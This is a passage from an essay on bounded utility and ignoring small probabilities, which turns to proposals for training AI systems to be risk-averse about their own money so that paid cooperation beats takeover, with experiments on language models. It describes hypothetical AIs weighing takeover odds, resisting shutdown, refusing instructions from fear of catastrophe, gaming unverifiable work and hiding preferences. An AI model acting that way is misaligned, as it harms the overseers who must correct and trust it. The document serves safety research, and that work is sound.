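Beckstead and Thomas object that this rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but every exact way those years could go has a probability far below any sensible threshold. If the agent lists these separately, it ignores them all. They suggest a better version, tail discounting, in which the agent sorts the possible payoffs from worst to best, sets aside the extremes at both ends and maximises the expected value of the rest, using the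 extremes only to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, it sets aside the worst and the best millionth of the distribution. Tail discounting doesn't depend on how one describes the outcomes, but the agent has to know the whole distribution well enough to find its ends.

Any threshold gives strange results near it. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives counts as no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million also accepts the devil's first 13,808 swaps before it stops, and it still almost certainly dies that night. Raising the threshold to one in a hundred would stop the agent after 4,602 swaps, but it would then ignore many risks that people sensibly guard against.

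*Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025) tries to repair the view that agents should ignore very small probabilities. Driving one mile carries about a two-in-a-billion risk of death, so an agent that ignores risks below one in a hundred million would never wear a seatbelt if it considered each mile separately. The essay proposes evaluating the policy of wearing one instead, since the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. It also replaces the sharp threshold with a weight that falls smoothly to zero as the probability shrinks, and adds together the probabilities of outcomes with similar payoffs before discounting them.

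Each repair introduces another choice. The agent needs a rule for which decisions belong to the same policy, and a system that runs as thousands of copies would have to decide whether to count all their decisions together. The agent also needs a rule for how similar two payoffs must be to be combined. The essay describes a gamble on which its method fails, with two million equally likely outcomes, each worth a hundred times as much as the last. No two are similar enough to combine, so an agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores them all. The author replies, fairly, that no theory handles this gamble well, though a bounded utility function does give it a definite value. An earlier proposal, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), tries to derive the threshold from an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but it too concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

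### The money pump

A more general objection is that agents that ignore small probabilities will pay for things they could have had for free. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that such agents violate two von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, independence and continuity, which lets others exploit them.

Violating independence can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and holds a ticket that is worthless unless an event with a probability of one in 10,000 happens. If the event happens, the agent can choose between 5 units of utility for sure and a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 units. It would then choose the gamble, which has an expected value of 10 units.

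Before the event, however, the overall chance of winning the gamble is only one in 10 million, which the agent treats as zero. It knows that it would choose the gamble later, so it now considers its ticket worthless. A ticket that only pays 5 if the event happens is worth 5/10,000 = 0.0005, because one in 10,000 is well above the threshold. The agent will therefore pay, say, 0.0001 to have the gamble removed from its ticket. But it could have had the same result for free by keeping the ticket and choosing the 5 if the event happened.

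The loss is small only because the prizes are small. If both were a million times larger, the agent would give up as much as 500 units to remove an option it was free to decline. With unbounded utility, there is no limit to how much it might give up. Smoothing the threshold does not help as long as some positive probabilities get no weight, because one can choose the event's probability so that the gamble's probability is one of them.

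The agent could avoid the fee through "resolute choice", which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. It would keep its ticket and plan to take the 5. But if the event happened, it would have to turn down a gamble that it then considered twice as good. Kosonen examines this and several other responses, and still considers the money pump based on independence a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

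## What a bounded utility function does and what it costs

An agent with a bounded utility function can refuse the mugger without treating any probability as zero. It still maximises expected utility, so it satisfies independence and avoids the money pump that troubles agents who ignore small probabilities. But the bound makes the agent timid, so it has the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas find in timidity.

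### Two ways to set a limit

Let w be the quantity the agent cares about, such as money, happy years or total reward. Two simple bounded utility functions are w/(w + K) and 1 − e^(−αw). Both are 0 when w is 0 and approach 1 as w grows. The first reaches one half when w equals K. The second reaches one half when w is about 0.69/α, so a larger α makes it rise faster. The table uses K = 100 and α = 1/100.

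| w | w/(w + 100) | 1 − e^(−w/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Both parameters also set how cautious the agent is. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by how quickly the slope of the utility function falls, relative to the slope itself. For the exponential function, this equals α at every level of wealth, a property called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Researchers have also used CARA as a target in training AI models. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) notes that many consider it unrealistic, because people usually worry less about a given risk as they get richer. For w/(w + K), absolute risk aversion is 2/(w + K), which falls as w grows.

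Both formulas assume that w is never negative. The exponential function has no lower limit, and in *Machine Learning Markets* (2011), traders with this utility can take on unlimited debts. The other formula fails at w = −K, where it divides by zero. A designer who wants both an upper and a lower limit can use w/(|w| + K), which stays between −1 and 1.

### The largest price for a long shot

Suppose utility always lies between 0 and 1, and a stranger offers a reward with probability p in exchange for something worth c units of utility to the agent. The reward can add at most 1 to the agent's utility, so a chance p of receiving it adds at most p to expected utility. If c is greater than p, the agent refuses, whatever the stranger promises. The same rule covers threats, because carrying out a threat can lower utility by at most 1.

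Suppose Bostrom's Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days and has the utility function w/(w + 10,000), where w is the number of happy days. His utility is 0.5. Losing the equivalent of one happy day lowers it by 0.000025, and no reward can raise it by more than about 0.5. The mugger would therefore have to convince him that the chance of receiving the reward is above one in 20,000. If Pascal puts that chance at one in 10 quadrillion, he should refuse however many days the mugger promises.

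This protection depends on the limit being low. If the limit is 10⁵⁰ times the utility the agent would give up, a mugger who promises a large enough reward can make a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance worth up to 10¹⁰ times that loss. A very high limit therefore lets in nearly all the long shots it was meant to keep out, though a designer might want one to avoid interfering with ordinary decisions. With the utility function w/(w + K), an agent that starts near zero refuses to give up one unit for chances below about 1/K. To make it refuse chances below one in a billion, the designer has to set K at about a billion units or less, and the agent will then lose interest in gains well beyond K.

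### A limit still needs a rule for time

A capped function of an undiscounted total gives the same value to a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever, because both totals are infinite. A designer therefore has to combine the cap with a rule for time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two streams total 100 and 200, and the utility function 1 − e^(−w/100) gives them values of 0.632 and 0.865. The agent then prefers the stream of 2, and would accept up to a 27 percent risk of getting nothing to have it instead of a certain stream of 1.

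Combining the limit with overtaking works less well. The agent could compare expected capped totals up to each date and choose the option that is ahead from some date on. It would then prefer 2 forever to 1 forever if both were certain. But suppose that choosing 2 forever carries a one-in-a-million risk of getting 0 forever. The certain 1 forever is then ahead from step 1,382 on, because by that point the capped totals for 1 forever and 2 forever are both so close to the limit that the gain from doubling the rewards is smaller than the expected loss from the risk. The same happens however small the risk is, so the agent would never accept any risk of getting 0 forever in order to double all its future rewards.

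Discounting before capping also makes the agent less risk-averse towards later gambles. The total multiplies a gamble played h steps from now by γʰ, so the agent's risk aversion towards it is αγʰ instead of α. At γ = 0.99, risk aversion towards a gamble 100 steps away is 37 percent of α. An agent that restarts the calculation at every step will therefore be more cautious at step 100 than it had planned to be, and may abandon its plan. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that one can still compute the best plan by working backwards from the final step, but only with a utility function that changes from step to step.

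### Gains the agent passes up

In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An upgrade would make the machine save 10,000 lives, with a 1 percent chance that it would fail and save only 999. With the next upgrade, it would save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it failed, and so on. Each upgrade almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. An agent with utility w/(w + 1,000), where w is the number of lives saved, accepts the first six upgrades and refuses the seventh. If the machine starts, the agent has given up a 99 percent chance of saving nine billion more people to avoid a 1 percent chance of saving one fewer.

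The shape of the function affects when such refusals begin. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. Gamble A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Gamble B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If w is years of happiness minus years of misery, the function 1 − e^(−w/100) favours A, because 10¹⁰ years leave almost nothing to gain. The function w/(w + 100) favours B, because it is still 10⁻⁸ short of its limit after 10¹⁰ years, and the extra second of misery lowers it by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. It would also favour A if A gave a trillion years on heads.

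We have little sense of how much better 10⁸⁰ years would be than 10¹⁰, so our intuitions about this case may be unreliable. The raffle is harder to dismiss, because billions of lives are at stake and the chance of success is high.

A lower limit makes the agent reckless about very bad outcomes. With the utility function w/(|w| + 100), 10,000 years of suffering have a utility of −0.9901. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of no suffering and a 99 percent chance of a billion years of suffering has an expected utility of −0.9900, so the agent takes it. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially implausible, since further years of misery do not seem to become less bad. But without a lower limit, a mugger who uses threats can exploit the agent.

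### Close to the limit

At w = 1,000, another unit of w adds 1/121 as much utility as the first one did under w/(w + 100), and about 1/22,000 as much under 1 − e^(−w/100). These smaller gains do not by themselves make the agent indifferent, because its choices stay the same if everything it can affect shrinks by the same factor. But if its objective also includes a separate penalty, for example for using electricity, that penalty does not shrink, so the agent would give up a great deal of w to avoid a small penalty when utility is near its limit.

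Rounding can make the indifference complete. In the standard 64-bit number format, a computer rounds 1 − e^(−w/100) to exactly 1 once w passes about 3,750. A programmer can avoid this up to much larger values of w by storing −e^(−w/100) instead, which leads to the same choices.

Bounding an agent's utility does not make it stop working. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has made 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Once it is 99 percent sure it has succeeded, it can still increase its expected utility by raising that probability to 99.9 percent. If nothing in its objective penalizes further effort, it will recount the paperclips, make spares, guard them and resist being switched off before it has finished checking.

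The limit makes the agent less willing to gamble. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.95 from carrying on as usual, and is considering a plan to seize power that would give it a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It will go ahead only if the plan has more than a 95 percent chance of success, whereas an agent with unbounded utility might accept a 1 percent chance. The limit therefore discourages agents that already expect to do well from risky attempts to seize power, but not from attempts that are almost certain to work.

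### Happy lives in ancient Egypt

If an agent's utility is a bounded function of the total number of happy lives in history, its choices can depend on lives it cannot affect. Suppose its utility is w/(w + 100), where w is that total, and it can either create 100 happy lives for certain or take an even chance of creating 250 or none. If nobody else has ever lived happily, it takes the certain option, which has an expected utility of 0.5, against 0.357 for the gamble. If 1,000 people have already lived happily, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.9175, against 0.9167 for the certain option. The agent switches to the gamble when the number of past happy lives exceeds 400, so it might have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before choosing.

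The agent therefore violates background independence, a premise of Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. The objection that choices should not depend on ancient Egypt comes from population ethics. Philosophers have used it against the view that a world is as good as the average life in it, because on that view, whether someone should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

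The problem is smaller in practice if K is large. Suppose 10¹¹ people have lived happily and K is also 10¹¹. A 10 percent error in the historical count changes the agent's risk aversion by about 5 percent, which would rarely affect a decision.

But the background also affects how well the bound protects the agent. If the utility function is w/(w + K) and b happy lives already exist, the agent will give up one life for a chance of just over 1/(b + K) of a large enough reward. With K = 100, that chance is about one in 200 if 100 people have lived happily, and about one in 100 billion if 100 billion have. A happier past therefore makes the agent more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. With the utility function 1 − e^(−w/100), the threshold is about one in 100, whatever the past was like.

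### Why only linear and exponential utilities ignore the background

The exponential function avoids the problem because a fixed background b multiplies every difference in expected utility by the same positive number, e^(−αb). Under linear utility, the background adds the same amount to every option.

No other increasing utility function has this property. Suppose a background of b never changes how an agent ranks gambles. The functions u(w) and u(w + b) then represent the same preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they can differ only in their zero and unit, so

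u(w + b) = A(b)u(w) + B(b).

If u is smooth, comparing slopes gives u′(w + b) = A(b)u′(w). Setting w to 0 gives A(b) = u′(b)/u′(0), so the function g(w) = u′(w)/u′(0) satisfies g(w + b) = g(w)g(b). Since g is smooth, it must be an exponential e^(kw). If k is 0, the slope is constant and utility is linear. If k is negative, utility is a constant minus a multiple of e^(−αw), with α = −k. If k is positive, utility grows exponentially and the agent seeks risk. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* describes the result as already known.

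If w can be arbitrarily high or low, none of these functions has both an upper and a lower limit. To see why, suppose u has both. Shifting the function sideways by b does not change either limit, so A(b) must be 1 and B(b) must be 0. Then u(w + b) = u(w) for every b, so the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. If w is never negative, 1 − e^(−αw) stays between 0 and 1 and still ignores the background. But an objective that counts suffering or debts can have totals below zero, so its designer has to choose between ignoring the background and having both limits.

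The result also matters for planning, because an agent's background includes the reward it has already collected. Marthe and colleagues studied undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, and considered objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of total reward. They proved that step-by-step backward planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the objective is the expected total, an exponential utility, or equivalent to one of these. An agent with utility w/(w + 100) refuses the gamble above if it has collected nothing and accepts it if it has collected 1,000. It therefore has to include a running total in its description of the situation, which makes planning require much more computation.

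With exponential utility, an agent's choices still depend on the scale of the values involved. In Wilkinson's example, the agent chooses between a certain value of 1 and a 90 percent chance of 2. With α = 1/100, it prefers the gamble, but if both values are multiplied by more than about 220, it prefers the certain option. Wilkinson argues that multiplying every value by the same number should not change the ranking. Only linear utility passes both this test and the background test.

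### When the background is uncertain

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) extend the result to agents that do not know the background risk. They prove that linear and exponential functions are the only increasing utilities whose rankings never change when an independent background risk with an average of zero is added. One step of the proof adds a fair coin flip that wins or loses 1. On whole numbers, this leaves the ranking unchanged only if utility is linear, exponential, or a combination of a rising and a falling exponential. To rule out the combinations, they add a risk that wins 2 a third of the time and otherwise loses 1.

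If the background is not independent of the options, even exponential utility can give strange results. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a distant galaxy contains n happy lives with probability p and is otherwise empty. One option creates n lives here with a much smaller probability q, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. The other creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant galaxy is inhabited. With α = 1/100 and n = 10,000, the first option adds almost p × 10⁻¹² to expected utility and the second adds at most p × 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agent chooses the first.

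A bounded agent may also bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the records of its happy past are fake. If the records are accurate, utility is already near its upper bound, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if the records are fake to one that helps everyone alive if they are accurate.

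Very wide uncertainty can also leave an exponential agent unable to compare its options. The agent prefers a sure v to a probability ε of any prize, however large, only if 1 − e^(−αv) is at least ε, so α must be greater than ε/v. Wilkinson uses background distributions with a width of at least v/ε, which make a long shot with a large enough prize stochastically dominate the sure thing. With a background that wide, the probability of very bad pasts shrinks more slowly than their disutility grows, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity.

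Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* turns this into an argument for fanaticism. Russell had shown that no transitive ranking that respects stochastic dominance can ignore every unaffected background. Wilkinson replies that a ranking should at least ignore backgrounds that are independent of the agent's options, however wide their distributions. Combined with stochastic dominance, this requirement implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, including fanaticism. The argument is strong, but it also weakens the charge that it is absurd for distant facts to matter, because on Wilkinson's view they still matter when they are correlated with the agent's options. Both sides therefore have to accept some dependence on facts about ancient Egypt.

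Another idea is to limit the difference the agent makes instead of the total. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* hoped that this would solve the problem, but worried that it would lead to intransitive choices. The following three options, compared across three equally likely cases, show that it can lead to such choices.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
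|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Y | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Z | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose the agent values a change of d from its current holding at d/(|d| + 100). Swapping X for Y gains 100 in two cases, worth 0.5 each, and loses 200 in the third, worth −0.667. The average is positive, so the agent swaps. For the same reason, it swaps Y for Z and then Z for X, ending up where it started.

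### Whether a designer may choose the limit

A common objection is that a utility function "is not up for grabs". It describes what someone cares about, so a person who thinks the second billion lives matter as much as the first should not give up that view just to escape a puzzle. Wilkinson similarly argues that the hundredth dollar or apple can reasonably be worth less than the first, but an extra unit of moral value is by definition worth one unit.

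This objection is less decisive than it sounds. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, utility represents choices between gambles and need not measure how good each outcome is. A person can believe that saving a billion people is a billion times as good as saving one, and still prefer saving one person for certain to a slightly better than one-in-a-billion chance of saving the billion. Christiano's proof also shows that preferences without an upper limit conflict with dominance, so a person who has them must already give up something else that seems obvious.

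A designer has more freedom, because a new system has no values until someone gives it an objective. If the system trades shares or runs a warehouse, a limit on the value it assigns to money or stock probably matches what its owners want. A limit on the value of total human welfare is harder to justify. Most people would not want a hospital's AI to give their lives less weight against its running costs because a billion other people are already doing well. A designer who still chooses such a limit takes a side in a moral dispute on behalf of people who may disagree.

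### Not knowing where the limit should be

A designer who is unsure what limit to set could average several utility functions, weighting each by its probability of being right. The result depends on how the designer scales them. Suppose K might be 100 or 10⁵⁰. If both versions of w/(w + K) run from 0 to 1, so does their average, and the refusal rule still holds. If the first unit is instead worth about 1 under both, the functions become Kw/(w + K), with limits of 100 and 10⁵⁰. Even if the larger K gets a probability of one in a billion, the average has a limit of about 10⁴¹. A chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ can then be worth as much as 10 units.

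Averaging bounded utility functions can produce an unbounded one. For example, if the limit is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each function is bounded. But their average limit is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and the averaged function grows without bound, roughly as the logarithm of w. Scaling each function to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but a theory with no upper limit can't be scaled this way because it has no best value to set at 1. Beckstead and Thomas's result that any credence in such a theory makes the average fanatical therefore still applies, unless the designer leaves the theory out or caps it too.

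The agent may also discover that it can achieve far more than its designer expected. If its utility is already 0.99999, it would refuse any gamble with more than a one in 100,000 chance of losing everything, however much it could gain. The designer could let K grow with the amount the agent believes it can achieve. But then the same w gives less utility whenever the agent learns of new opportunities, so it could keep its utility high by not looking for them.

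## Training models to value resources at a diminishing rate

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have a limit on how much they value their own money. Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Setting this limit doesn't require taking a side in a moral dispute, as limiting the value of human welfare would.

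The proposal is meant for cases where alignment fails. Suppose an AI ends up caring only about paperclips. If it works obediently, it never gets to make any, so it has little to lose by trying to take over. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money on paperclips, after some vetting. But if the AI values every paperclip equally and thinks a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success, it will only accept a deal worth more than half the universe. An AI that is nearly satisfied after a few hundred dollars would accept far less.

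### The price of cooperation

Forethought recommends the CARA function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's net worth in dollars plus the present discounted value of its future payments. In the main example, α is 0.01. Suppose a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one brings it an enormous fortune. The fortune has a utility of almost 1, so an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success has an expected utility of almost 0.5.

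Suppose also that the AI sees a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, and otherwise expects nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so the payment must exceed 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98 percent of the universe.

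If the AI estimates the chance of payment as p and the chance of a successful takeover as q, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 | $118,000 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million |
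| 50% | 50% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

Dividing α by 10,000 multiplies every payment by 10,000. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, a payment of $3.94 million is equivalent to a wage of about $1,000 a day. Even that might be affordable, because Forethought expects a day of superintelligent labour to be worth much more. At α = 0.01, the equivalent wage is about 10 cents a day. Copies of a model may not care about one another's income, so Forethought would pay each running copy separately.

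A larger α makes takeover even less attractive but encourages petty theft. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. It cooperates if α = 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.07.

Forethought chose constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) partly because, with exponential utility, the wealth an agent already has doesn't affect which gambles it prefers. The AI therefore doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and a trainer can tell which gamble the AI should choose without knowing what it owns.

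### Tying payments to reward

The simplest way to train this preference with real money is to offer the AI small gambles, reward the choice with the higher CARA utility, and pay out the winnings. Forethought also describes Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, which works during ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer pays the AI after each reward and sets the payment so that the AI's utility from money rises in proportion to the reward.

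Suppose each unit of reward should add 0.1 to utility, with α = 0.01 and no discounting. The first unit then earns the AI $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. A tenth unit would require an infinite payment, so the developer has to choose a scale that keeps utility below 1. Under this rule, the AI's expected utility from money is 0.1 times its expected reward, so any policy that increases one increases the other.

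This exact match is also a weakness, because an AI that cares only about reward, not the money, would behave the same way throughout training. The method therefore cannot distinguish it from an AI with the intended preference. The method also has no effect in tasks where total reward can take only two values, because every agent then maximises the chance of the higher one. Forethought suggests getting around this by letting the AI bet on its own success.

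An AI trained to value resources at a diminishing rate need not be timid with other people's money. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader who is cautious about personal wealth but whose bonus scheme rewards bold trades for the fund.

### Takeover as a way to prevent disaster

CARA utility has no lower limit, so an AI that can suffer large losses is extremely averse to risking them. In Forethought's example, an AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI like this might take over just to prevent a disaster.

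Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and only a successful takeover would prevent this disaster. If the AI rebels, it fails half the time, so the chance of disaster is 10 percent, compared with 20 percent if it cooperates. But if the AI has received its $394, it can make 394 blue paperclips, which make the disaster about 51 times less bad by its own measure. Cooperation leads to a 10.2 percent chance of this milder disaster and a 9.8 percent chance of the full one. The AI prefers that to a 10 percent chance of the full disaster, so it cooperates.

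The margin is tiny because $394 is only just above the minimum, which is again 100 × ln 51 because the 20 percent cancels out of the calculation. The result depends on whether the payment still does some good when disaster strikes. If the disaster also destroyed the blue paperclips, the AI would face a 20 percent chance of the full disaster by cooperating and 10 percent by rebelling, so it would rebel.

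The same fear could make an AI refuse instructions. If it is 90 percent sure that it could use its payment even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about 10. If the risk starts very low, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would need to be 99.9 percent sure to follow it. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and considers CARA a better fit for an AI that follows instructions within fixed limits.

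### Takeover as a way to reduce uncertainty

Cooperating may be less safe than it looks for a risk-averse AI that cares about the distant future. Spending even $394 could change who meets whom and which people are born, and so how many paperclips the world eventually makes. The AI would dislike this uncertainty, and taking over would give it control of these effects.

Forethought calculates that this uncertainty hardly changes how much money the AI needs to forgo a takeover attempt. If a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the AI needs enough money for 392.95 paperclips when the future is otherwise certain, and at most 393.18 when it is not. The difference is small because the uncertainty makes both accepting the money and failing at a takeover worse.

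Forethought states this result for any distribution of the uncertainty, but it fails when the uncertainty is very wide. Every option then has an expected utility of minus infinity under exponential utility, so no payment can make cooperation the better option.

### Whether the preference would last

An AI that prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe might come to think this preference is foolish. Forethought replies that the preference has no internal defect that would lead the AI to drop it. The preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so the usual money pumps don't work against the AI.

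Many risk-averse agents would turn down a favourable bet once but accept a long series of such bets, so they might start taking risks once they realise that they, or many copies of them, will face the same choice repeatedly. Repetition doesn't have this effect on an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because it values a series of independent bets at the sum of the values it places on each bet separately. If it values each bet at less than nothing, it will turn down the whole series too.

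This shows that a CARA agent is coherent, but coherence alone doesn't keep an agent's values fixed. Beckstead and Thomas's point about averaging theories also applies here, because even a slight doubt about the limit could make the AI fanatical.

### When the AI expects to win

If an AI thinks a takeover attempt is at least as likely to succeed as it is to be paid for cooperating, no offer will work. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful systems and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Weaker systems might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test, or that someone is watching. Developers could pay them to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help align their successors.

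In comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader worried that cautious AIs would wait until they could win, whereas a bolder AI might try too early and fail, giving strong evidence of danger. Thornley replied that an AI would try only if it had a real chance of success, and that developers could get evidence more safely by giving an AI $100, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, promising not to punish it for disobeying, and seeing what it did with the money.

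The reader still expected a failed takeover to convince more people than such an experiment would. The reader also suspected that a company would keep retraining any model that accepted deals until the model refused them, which might select for worse motives. No choice of α would prevent this, because the problem comes from the company's incentives.

### Work that nobody can check

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised a problem about using these AIs for alignment research. If humans ask one for a plan to make its successor safe, and pay only if the plan convinces them, the AI does best by writing a convincing plan, whether or not the plan would work. Thornley answered that developers should pay a base amount for any plan without an obvious trick in it, and add a bonus later if humanity survives and approves of the work.

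The limit on utility leaves little room for that bonus. An AI with α = 0.01 that is sure of $500 already has a utility of 0.993 out of a maximum of 1, so no bonus can add more than 0.007. It would reject an honest plan that carried a 0.7 percent risk of losing the $500, whatever the bonus. A base payment of $100 leaves 0.37 for the bonus, but on its own it deters only an AI that puts its chance of takeover below 63 percent. The room left for the bonus and this deterrence threshold always add up to 1, so raising guaranteed pay to strengthen deterrence reduces the possible incentive for good work by the same amount.

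Alex Mallen, who writes for the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that risk aversion also conflicts with good motives. An AI that wanted to solve alignment or coordinate a slowdown would sometimes have to take risks to gain resources. Mallen saw the proposal as a possible backup if misalignment looks likely, the AI's chance of takeover is below about 80 percent, and a pause is impossible.

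Thornley agreed that it should be a backup. He suggested that developers could instruct the AI during training to pick the risk-averse option. An obedient AI would then pick it out of obedience and keep its good motives. But the right answers would be weaker evidence of risk aversion, since an AI could give them without being risk-averse.

### Satisfying preferences a model already has

Mallen had made a related proposal in March 2026, in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. Developers would find out which unintended things a model already wants, rather than train it to have a new attitude to money. They would then give it the things that are easy to provide, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. For example, if a model wants high scores, a developer can compute a training update with the maximum score and never apply it to the model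 in use.

Mallen compares such wants to hunger, which is harmless in a well-fed person but can drive a starving one to steal. A satisfied model might also focus more on doing good research and less on making it look good.

To find the right reward, the developer gives the model a choice on a real task. The model can take a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a bonus for good work, or a gamble with a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the model is roughly indifferent between the two. If all the model's unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, it should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that the developer will keep providing the reward.

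Mallen tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task, and Mallen paid the $55. In the other it rejected both options. Two attempts are weak evidence of what the model wants, but they show how hard it is to find the right payment if a model has no preferences of its own or won't admit to them.

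Meeting the wants that take few resources to satisfy could make things worse. If those wants account for 90 percent of a model's motivation and a desire for power accounts for the other 10 percent, then once they are satisfied, the model would act mostly on its desire for power. The risk of losing its rewards if caught would still give it a reason not to seek power, but the developer would need good evidence that it had no such desire.

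### How cautious models already are

Ordinary safety training already changes how models treat risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied how 50 language models make economic decisions and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent decrease in its risk appetite. The models remained more cautious when the researchers prompted them not to be, and this caution also affected their economic forecasts.

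Ouyang and colleagues see this partly as a drawback, because a cautious model may turn down risks worth taking. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes caution only about the AI's own resources. An adviser's caution with a client's money is a separate matter, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses in terms of how an AI should relate to its user's attitude to risk.

A model's attitude to risk can also depend on how it learns the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models with human subjects and with an agent that maximises expected payoff. They varied whether the odds were stated or had to be learned from experience, and whether the choice came with an explanation. Reasoning models behaved differently from conversational ones, so a result from one type may not hold for the other.

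### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so the caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this on hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, checked progress with prizes of up to $1 million, and then tested the models on prizes as much as 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Dollar amounts that large have no meaning in today's economy, so the researchers told the models to treat them as correspondingly large quantities of resources.

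In each test, an option called "Cooperate" offered a higher chance of a modest gain and "Rebel" offered a lower chance of a much larger one. An agent with α = 0.01 would cooperate and a risk-neutral one would rebel. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | How it worked | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answered as released | 2% |
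| Supervised fine-tuning | It imitated 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but 300 of the questions had two or more equally good best options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | It learned from 600 pairs to prefer the risk-averse answer to the one with the higher expected value | 52% |
| Activation steering | The researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards risk aversion as it ran | 39% |

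The percentages are averages over five training runs. Zhang and colleagues saw similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. The training did not significantly lower scores on a general knowledge test, and the caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. The researchers also trained a separate model to score reasoning. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning 99.6 percent of the time, though ranking reasoning is easier than giving the right answer.

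They concluded that the caution does not yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best models rebelled about a third of the time. A model with a 70 percent chance of cooperating on each of three independent occasions would cooperate on all three only about a third of the time.

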